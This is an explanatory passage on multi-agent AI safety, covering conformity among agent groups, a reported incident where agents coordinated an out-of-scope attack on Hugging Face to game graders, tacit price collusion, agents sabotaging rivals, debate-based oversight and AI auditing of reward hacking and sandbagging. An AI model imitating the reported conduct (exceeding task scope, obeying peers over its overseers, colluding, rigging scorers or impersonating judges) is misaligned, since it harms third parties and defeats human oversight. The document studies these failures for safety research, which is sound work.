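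In the DeGroot example, agent 1 has five times the influence of each colleague. When errors are independent, the most accurate weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each member's errors, so this influence is justified only if agent 1's errors have a fifth of the variance of each colleague's. Its typical error would then be about 45% as large as theirs. The group would be as accurate as seven ordinary members with equal influence, whereas a plain average would be only as accurate as about four. If agent 1 is no better than the others, its influence makes the three-member group only as accurate as 1.8 members with equal influence.

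A developer can tell a well-informed leader from a dominant one by examining cases where the leader first disagreed with most of the group and the right answer is known. Suppose the leader was right in 60 of 100 such cases. If the group ended up with the leader's answer in 55 of those 60 cases and in 8 of the other 40, it is responding to something that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. If another group did so in 55 of the 60 and 36 of the 40, it follows the leader about 90% of the time whether the leader is right or wrong. The two groups would look much the same to someone who checked only the cases where the leader was right.

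A more convincing test is to run the same case several times, giving the decisive fact to a different agent each time while keeping the roles the same. If influence depends on knowledge, it should shift to whichever agent has the fact. If the coordinator's view prevails even when the tester has the fact, the cause is more likely to be the coordinator's title, position or way of arguing. Moving the title to another agent, or having agents submit their answers anonymously, can help separate these explanations.

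A good record on such tests is weaker evidence about a dishonest agent, which could be accurate in ordinary cases and lie only when the stakes are high. It is also weak evidence if the leader is wrong in few of the test cases. To learn whether a safety lead would listen to a coder that had found a real danger, a developer may have to create cases in which the coder is right and the lead starts out wrong.

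## How bad conduct spreads through a whole group

A group can also go wrong without a dominant member. If most agents already behave badly and each follows the others' example, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the rest still see a majority behaving the same way.

### Majorities that keep themselves going

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured when this happens in groups of 50 agents, all built on the same model. Each agent supported one of two opinions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. At every step, a program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of what all the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Agents gave no reasons and remembered nothing, not even their own last answer. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

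Let *m* be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, so that *m* runs from −1 to 1. For almost every model and pair, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

*P* = ½(1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* how far the model leans towards the first opinion of its own accord. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up both with one another and with an outside field.

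Suppose β = 2 and *h* = 0.1. An agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 60% of the time, but if 80% of the others support the second opinion, it chooses the first only 12% of the time. The group settles where the agents' choices reproduce the majority they see, which means that

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

With these values, if more than about 40% of the agents in a large group start with the first opinion, nearly all the agents end up supporting it. If fewer do, about 97% end up supporting the second opinion, even though the model is biased toward the first.

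A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the leaning, in either direction, is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27, so a group with *h* = 0.3 would return to the first opinion from any starting point. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for a small GPT-5 model. When De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of agents against the model's leaning, the formula correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed there from those where they recovered.

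The researchers then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. In the example with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, 15 stubborn agents are enough to change the opinion of 50 ordinary ones. The 50 do not change back when the stubborn agents leave, because each still sees a large majority for the new opinion. In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the position of 50 Gemma agents on whether to classify people by gender identity or biological sex. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's position only while they were present. For some pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough.

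"Misaligned" is a strong word here, since it means only that a group settled on the option its model didn't favor, and one pair of options was tea and coffee. Nobody asked the agents to do anything harmful. They had no arguments to weigh, and the researchers turned the models' reasoning off or down to a minimum where they could, so the agents had little to go on except the count. Still, the experiment shows that a group's position can depend on its history even when no member remembers it, so a developer who inspected such a group after an attacker had left would find only ordinary agents.

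De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because more advanced models followed the majority more closely both in this study and in their earlier work on coordination in large groups. They also point out that agents respond to the majority they see, so a few agents that post constantly could have the effect of a much larger number.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software, and intended each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

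Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way. On 8 July, one of them left a request for help in a shared software store, and others found it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board. Most of the discussion was about how to make impossible tasks look solved. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI would score their work. They believed a grader would check their methods. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no such check existed, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

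The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% once one agent confirmed that a way into Hugging Face worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

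An agent could also settle a peer's doubts by telling it to proceed. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission to harm them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and continued. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority over it, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. The first agent was submissive because it followed a peer that had no more authority than it did.

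Some agents gave up their own chances of success for the group. Recruiters looked for agents that were running out of time and pressed them to try experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks. One agent agreed, reasoning that it should "obey collective", but then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent urged it to honour its commitment because the result would help hundreds of others, and the first agent appears to have gone ahead.

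### Objections that stayed inside the group

The agents did challenge one another. They developed conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO", mostly to avoid overwriting each other's work, and often respected them. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the board for consent or a veto. It dropped the idea after receiving a veto, apparently from the same agent that found the first working way into Hugging Face. So the group could correct one tactic in its attack while continuing the attack itself. The convention was also easy to abuse. An agent with a riskier proposal allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, received none, and proceeded.

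A few agents objected to the attack itself. Some read the board, judged the activity unethical and left, and OpenAI says that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But when an agent leaves quietly, the agents that remain don't hear its objection. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, refusals likewise left the work to agents willing to do it.

In about 1,300 agent transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to report anything and did not look for one. The investigation gives no example of an agent suggesting to its peers that they alert a human, so we can't tell from it whether they would have supported the agent or talked it out of the idea. Some agents treated the board as the authority. One that found a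 private key asked the board, rather than OpenAI, for urgent containment.

### How much of this was social influence

The 90% figure overstates how readily a typical agent would join an attack, because it excludes the tens of thousands of agents that never found the board. As Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, and their peers' conduct may mainly have helped them justify their own. OpenAI's technical report supports Anderson's account. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

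About 95% of the agents involved were also copies of one research model. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorized messaging had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. It suspects that the messaging came from training agents to work together. Copies of such a model, stuck on similar tasks, might have behaved in much the same way without influencing one another.

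The agents' reasoning suggests that both self-interest and peer influence played a part. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective (some gave more than one reason). Most therefore had a motive of their own, though they learned of the opportunity from the board. These counts come from an AI model's reading of the logs, which the investigators did not have time to check closely. It would take an experiment to separate the effect of learning a working method from the effect of knowing that peers use it. For example, investigators could give every agent the method but tell only some of them that hundreds of their peers were using it.

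OpenAI had also removed safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the systems that monitor agents' reasoning did not run on these tests. In a later test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often deployed agents would do this. It is better evidence of what agents achieve by objecting to one another when nobody outside the group is watching, although these agents had no instructions to check each other.

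### Collusion without a conversation

Agents on the message board could see arguments for and against what they were doing, but Anthropic found that a harmful norm can form with far less communication. In a pricing game, three to eight agents competed as sellers, each with the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

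Suppose five sellers pay 10 for each unit, and 100 customers buy from the cheapest seller in every round. If all five charge 15, each sells 20 units and earns 100 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 earns 499 in that round. But if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10, it earns nothing in later rounds, and after four of them it has made less than if it had kept charging 15. Each seller can work this out from the listings alone, so they can all keep prices high without anyone proposing a deal.

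Identical prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit price floor, because competition can also lead sellers to the same price, close to cost. Anthropic does not report how far above cost the matched prices stayed. Still, the result counts against the idea that agents with different objectives will keep each other honest. These sellers were rivals, but they all gained from high prices, and the customers had no agent in the group to object on their behalf.

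### When waiting for a human becomes costly

Agents can also stop deferring to humans because of what they expect other agents to do. In Agrawal and colleagues' game, each of the two advertising agents would wait for human approval if it were alone, but neither waits when the other is present, even though neither has changed its goals or been persuaded by the other.

An experiment by Anthropic shows a related kind of escalation. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing it. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. A Mythos Preview agent considered revoking its rivals' access. It recognised that this could harm real colleagues,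 but weighed that harm against the prospect of an endless fight that would make the system unusable.

Some of these groups corrected themselves. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or did not end within the four hours. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. In some Mythos runs, though, this correction came only after one agent had already won by force.

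Agents can end a conflict peacefully but still settle a question that their users should have decided. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which version of the program ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions in favour of the winner. One agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own version.

### Whether a warning is enough

Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that the spread of bad ideas was easy to prevent in the settings they tested. A mind virus is an idea or goal that leads agents who adopt it to pass it on. The researchers used a simple evolutionary algorithm to create mind viruses, then released them in a small team working on shared code and in a chain of agents that met briefly and lost their memory between sessions. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, though some still spread, and the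 most advanced models were mostly less susceptible. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. The researchers conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

This result is encouraging for anyone who can add a warning, but it may not carry over to something like the attack on Hugging Face. Whatever idea they carried, the evolved texts tended to share a style heavy on consciousness, persistence and science-fiction role-play, which may make them easy for a warned agent to recognise. The messages on OpenAI's board instead offered agents practical help with a problem they already had. Anderson suggests that the artificial ideas may have been easy to stop partly because it is hard to simulate ideas that would really spread.

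The wording of the instructions also seems to matter. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* reports that agents became more antisocial after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents, and that repeating their original instructions often made this worse. This doesn't contradict Papadopoulos and colleagues, because reminding an agent of its role is different from telling it what to watch for. But since a reminder can make behavior worse, a developer has to test it before relying on it.

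Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that the spread of misalignment among agents already in use is the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile in the near future, even if they start out with largely benign motives. This forecast is more pessimistic than the findings of Papadopoulos and colleagues, but they measured how far particular ideas spread among existing models, so both could be right.

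OpenAI is building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. This should help with cases like the agent that treated a peer's "GO" as permission. It may help less with the agents that joined because they saw a method that worked. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 75 gave no sign of having received an assignment from another agent.

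## Debate between two AIs before a judge

The agents on OpenAI's message board had similar goals, so few of them stood to gain by exposing what the others were doing. Judged debate gives two AIs opposite interests. They argue before a separate judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, and each earns a reward only if the judge sides with it. The judge makes the decision, whereas agents in peer debate revise their own answers and often end up agreeing.

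*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AIs answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. After training, a developer can ask for an answer without running a debate, hoping that the AI has learned to give answers it could defend.

Suppose the clinic had used a debate between two AIs, Alice and Bob, to check the change to its website. Alice says that no outsider will be able to read patients' names. Bob replies that the monitoring firm will. Alice says the firm can open only a folder of page-loading times, and Bob answers that the log of failed bookings goes into the same folder. Alice says the log goes elsewhere. They now disagree about one line in the settings, which a judge who has never read the code can look up. *Avoiding Obfuscation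 with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exchange, in which a dispute over a large piece of code narrows to which version of a software library is installed.

Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater who drops a claim and starts another argument loses, so Alice cannot escape that way. The rule keeps debates short. The judge sees one line of argument, which the debaters have narrowed to the point where they disagree.

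### How a simple judge could settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem from complexity theory. A polynomial-time judge is one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve while keeping its memory use within the same kind of limit, however long the computation takes. It includes perfect play in many board games with a limited number of turns. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right verdict if both debaters play perfectly. Working alone, such a judge can solve only a class of problems that most researchers believe is much smaller.

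If each debater makes one statement about a question *q*, Alice can win when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that there is a statement *x* for which the judge *H* rules in her favour whatever Bob's reply *y* is. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob picks the second half, which contains only 11 and 13. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks the second range. She claims one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge only has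 to check that her totals add up and that 15 is 3 × 5. For a billion numbers, the same procedure would take about 30 steps instead of four.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge can do even less work. For any problem that an efficient debate can settle, the number of points in the transcript the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues therefore call their result an analogy. Whether debate works with real judges depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

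"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on a small scale with a program that judged handwritten digits from six pixels. Two debaters could see the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. Its accuracy was only 74.4% when the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, so a liar gains a lot by not committing to one answer. The test also favored the honest debater, because neither side could lie about the pixels themselves.

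### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people played the debaters and the judges, mostly on physics questions. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics, such as changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement later in the debate. If the debater were an AI, its opponent could question a copy saved earlier, which would not know which meaning had since become convenient. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a false step that neither debater can locate.

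Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that it has factors, but there is no publicly known fast way for ordinary computers to find them. Alice claims that the number has no factors. She splits the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about one of the ranges, but he doesn't know which one to challenge. In the earlier example he did know, because he could count the primes.

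Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, since the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. But they could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they studied. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks a step at random will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time. An honest argument of the same length would look almost identical, so a judge who distrusted all long arguments would reject many honest ones.

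Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, Alice divides her claim into subclaims and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains points if the next round shows she was right, and loses points if it shows an error in the other direction. The debate continues with that subclaim until the last round, where human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

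Suppose Alice's claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each has a 90% chance of being true but that one of them must be false, so the claim as a whole fails. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and calls his estimate too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using somewhat more computation than Alice, can always find estimates that she cannot exploit by more than a small amount on average.

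An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can answer all her subclaims herself and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, since a 10% chance of error in each step could mean that one step is always wrong.

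Bob can defeat an unstable argument even if it is correct. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting claims, which is the safer mistake when accepting a false claim could do harm. But the protocol could be hard to use in training. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice is 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096 of a point, and a learning algorithm might not detect such a small advantage. Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so each level can have only a few. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected an error in how an earlier version of the theorem defined stability.

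### What judges do with real debates

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% when they answered unaided, according to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). Some of this gain probably came from the quotations rather than the arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where nothing was hidden from the judge, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering directly.

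Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer. This comparison can make debate look better than it is. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that the AI judge in one earlier study believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer form of consultancy, in which the consultant defended its own answer. The study tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual puzzles. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. For three of the pairs, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

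Debate made no difference with the other two pairs. The critic in those pairs was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer less often once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can easily measure beforehand whether a critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

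Debate may help human judges where it does not help AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of little-known scientific and technical questions. They recruited 507 people across five experiments and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. Judges chose between two statements before and after the debate.

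| Judge and arrangement | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% (could be chance) |

Debate corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the AI judges showed no comparable improvement.

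Debate may also be too demanding for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of advisers, this method scored 6.3 points higher than debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower for two stronger ones. However, if both advisers are wrong, working towards agreement could hide the error from the judge.

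### Training with debate

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train AI, so a test using models that aren't trained to debate covers only part of their proposal. In Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training debaters to win made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) gives the best evidence so far that debate can improve the answers themselves. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned the remaining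 share. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The stability is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall.

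Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested stronger debaters without training them by drawing many solutions and critiques from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions this way made them less accurate when there was no critic, and adding a critic prevented this. But selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable further gain. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that training with a fixed critic did no better than training with no critic. The results may differ because a solver needs long training to find ways around a fixed critic. Arcadia's main test also used only 28 questions.

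It is unclear how much the later rounds of a debate contribute. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge but not the standard one. Arcadia found that rebuttals helped with coding and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs. The theory depends on debaters narrowing a dispute over many rounds, but much of the benefit in these experiments came from a single good critique.

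### Whether lies are harder to defend

A judge who prefers a certain style favours whichever debater uses it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories in which one AI accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a style, such as jargon, fallacies or extra length, meant to exploit a weakness in human judgement. This shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers used a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

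People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed for each one, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap. The average is 52%, hardly better than guessing. People who focused on physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

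AI judges have similar weaknesses. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, their critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, but they also prevented critics from explaining subtle errors. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it was rewarded for rejecting them. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

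A critic can lie too, so the solver has to be able to refute false criticism. Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whichever side it favoured, but the critic learned to do this only slowly. It could learn to recognise right answers, so the difficulty was persuading the judge.

The central claim therefore seems to hold best when a lie commits the liar to something the judge can check, such as a pixel or a line in a settings file. It is much less secure when the dispute comes down to interpretation. In Carro and colleagues' panels of identical AI judges, minorities with the right answer gave way more often than those with the wrong one, while the reverse was true in mixed panels.

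### When the debaters share a blind spot or a motive

The prospect of winning gives Bob a reason to report a flaw he has noticed, but it does not help him notice one. Two copies of a model tend to make correlated errors. If neither debater realises that the clinic's log and the monitoring firm use the same folder, they will argue about something else and the judge may approve the change. Prover-estimator debate protects against flaws that Bob suspects but cannot locate, but he will still give a false subclaim a high probability if he is confident that it is true.

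Sincere mistakes may even be persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, which favours the truth only when their beliefs are true. A different model might notice what Alice missed, but Irving and colleagues warn that the debaters need roughly equal ability. Otherwise the stronger one may be able to tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute.

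If both debaters want to mislead the judge, debate relies on each wanting to win more than it wants to mislead. Kenton and colleagues tested this by telling the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to lead a weakened judge to the wrong verdict. Training largely overrode the solver's instruction, and the solver went back to solving the problems. Its peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without the misleading instructions. But the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts were worse.

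Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. The solver had only an instruction to mislead, while every round of training rewarded it for winning. A model that had acquired a hidden goal might deliberately lose some debates to protect it, and two copies with the same goal could each ignore the other's sabotage. Irving and colleagues consider a debater that hacks the system so that both sides always win, which would remove either side's reason to expose the other.

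A team of agents already at work has even less protection, because nobody adjusts its members according to who wins. The clinic could tell one agent to attack every change and another to defend it, but neither would lose anything by playing its role badly.

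## Tests, arbiters and auditors outside the group

A short program could settle the clinic's question about its booking site without a debate. It would log in with the monitoring firm's password, try to open the log of failed bookings, and halt the deployment if it succeeded. The result would be the same whether all five agents had approved the change or were still arguing about it.

This makes a test fundamentally different from another vote. Another reviewer adds protection only if its errors differ from the others', and other agents can persuade it to change its mind, whereas no message can change whether the file opens. The test still depends on the agents, because one of them has to think of trying the firm's password. If they all overlook the same problem, nobody writes the test that would expose it, which is why the clinic's change passed every existing test.

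Machine-checked proofs have a similar strength and a similar weakness. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, no matter how many people or models believe the result. But it cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so a valid proof may prove a different claim. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined statements that an AI had translated from ordinary language into Lean. Reviewers looked at 67 translations that Lean had accepted but an automatic criterion had rejected as unfaithful, and they agreed with the rejection in 54 cases.

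Some checks that look independent only test whether documents agree. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* tested a program that compares the numbers in a scientific report with the results file and the log of the calculation. The program flagged all 49 reports where these disagreed, but none of the 25 where the same wrong number appeared in all three. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer itself. In one case it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. The auditor also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be correct, and eight of those 12 contained real defects that the researcher had introduced by accident.

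Fixed rules and the AI auditor also complemented each other on tables of scientific data. The rules caught 92 of 140 faulty tables, the auditor caught 65, and together they caught 112. The auditor never detected duplicated rows, but it flagged as impossible an average radius of 1.6 for three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres.

### When checking is easier than doing the work

An outside check is most useful when checking a result takes much less effort than producing it. Opening one file proves that the clinic's site exposes patients' names, even if it took days to find the combination of settings that caused this. The claim that no outsider can read the names is much harder to check, because each failed attempt leaves other routes untested.

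Checking is also hard when nobody has said what counts as correct. In the main experiment of *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, auditors from three model families missed 57 of 110 defective programs. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the written instructions did not specify the behaviour that the hidden tests required. In another experiment, auditors received one step of a scientific program with a description of the whole problem, and flagged 68.7% of correct programs as defective. When the description presented the step as the task, they flagged 36.0%, but they also caught fewer of the defective programs (72.8%, down from 87.7%).

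Long-term harm may become measurable only when it is too late to prevent. The bank in Shen and colleagues' consultancy would have learned how its loans affected borrowers only after they had refinanced several times. It could have tracked an early sign, such as the share of borrowers who fall behind in the first six months, but people would have to agree that this predicts the harm. Disputes over values are even harder to settle with a test. A test of the sepsis program can count untreated patients and dollars spent, but it can't determine how much the hospital should pay to avoid missing one more case.

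### The flaw-finding swarm and its arbiter

Security flaws suit outside checking because confirming a reported flaw is usually easier than finding it. In Anthropic's August 2026 search, the 45 agents reviewed one another's findings, but a separate arbiter agent with no findings of its own to defend decided whether each submission was valid and new.

The swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the totals are not directly comparable. The swarm used about four times as many tokens, and it found roughly half of its flaws outside the core code, while the independent agents were restricted to that code. The swarm's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of search, which may have helped them outside the core code. Both totals are for agents running on Mythos Preview, and a swarm running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

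Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the swarm missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. This overlap suggests roughly how many flaws both searches missed. If the 21 were a random sample of the flaws in the core code, the swarm found about 57% of all the flaws there. It found about 133, which implies a total of about 233, and both searches would have missed about 90 of these. The real number is probably higher, because flaws that are easy for one group to find tend to be easy for the other.

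An arbiter can't reduce that number, because it rules only on what the agents submit. It can keep out false or repeated findings, but Anthropic's comparison did not include a swarm without an arbiter, so it does not measure how much the arbiter contributed. The task was also forgiving, because one agent missing a flaw did not undermine another agent's work, whereas a coder's mistake can undermine the work of others in a software team.

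### How reliably AI audits AI

An auditor that reads agents' transcripts has a harder job than the arbiter, because nobody has pointed it to a suspected problem. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested five models as auditors, including GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. They used transcripts from METR (2025), which collected 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks and had people review 2,690 of them. The auditors looked for reward hacking (cheating for a good score) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below ability).

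The best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging at a setting where they wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts. In one case, an agent had edited the function that scored its work so that any answer would pass, and every auditor recognised this. Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to audit the transcripts, although a different prompt might have changed that.

Catch rates may be lower in real use than in these tests. METR produced the sandbagging examples by telling a model to sabotage its work, then editing mentions of the instruction out of the model's reasoning. It warns that such examples are often obvious, and that agents might sometimes use subtler methods. The collection contains only 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking.

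Hall and Thompson also ask whether an auditor would favour models from its own company, but they have only begun to study this. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* offers some ambiguous evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the programs. Eight readings by an auditor from another company blocked 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones, while eight readings by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked only 3.6% and 3.3%.

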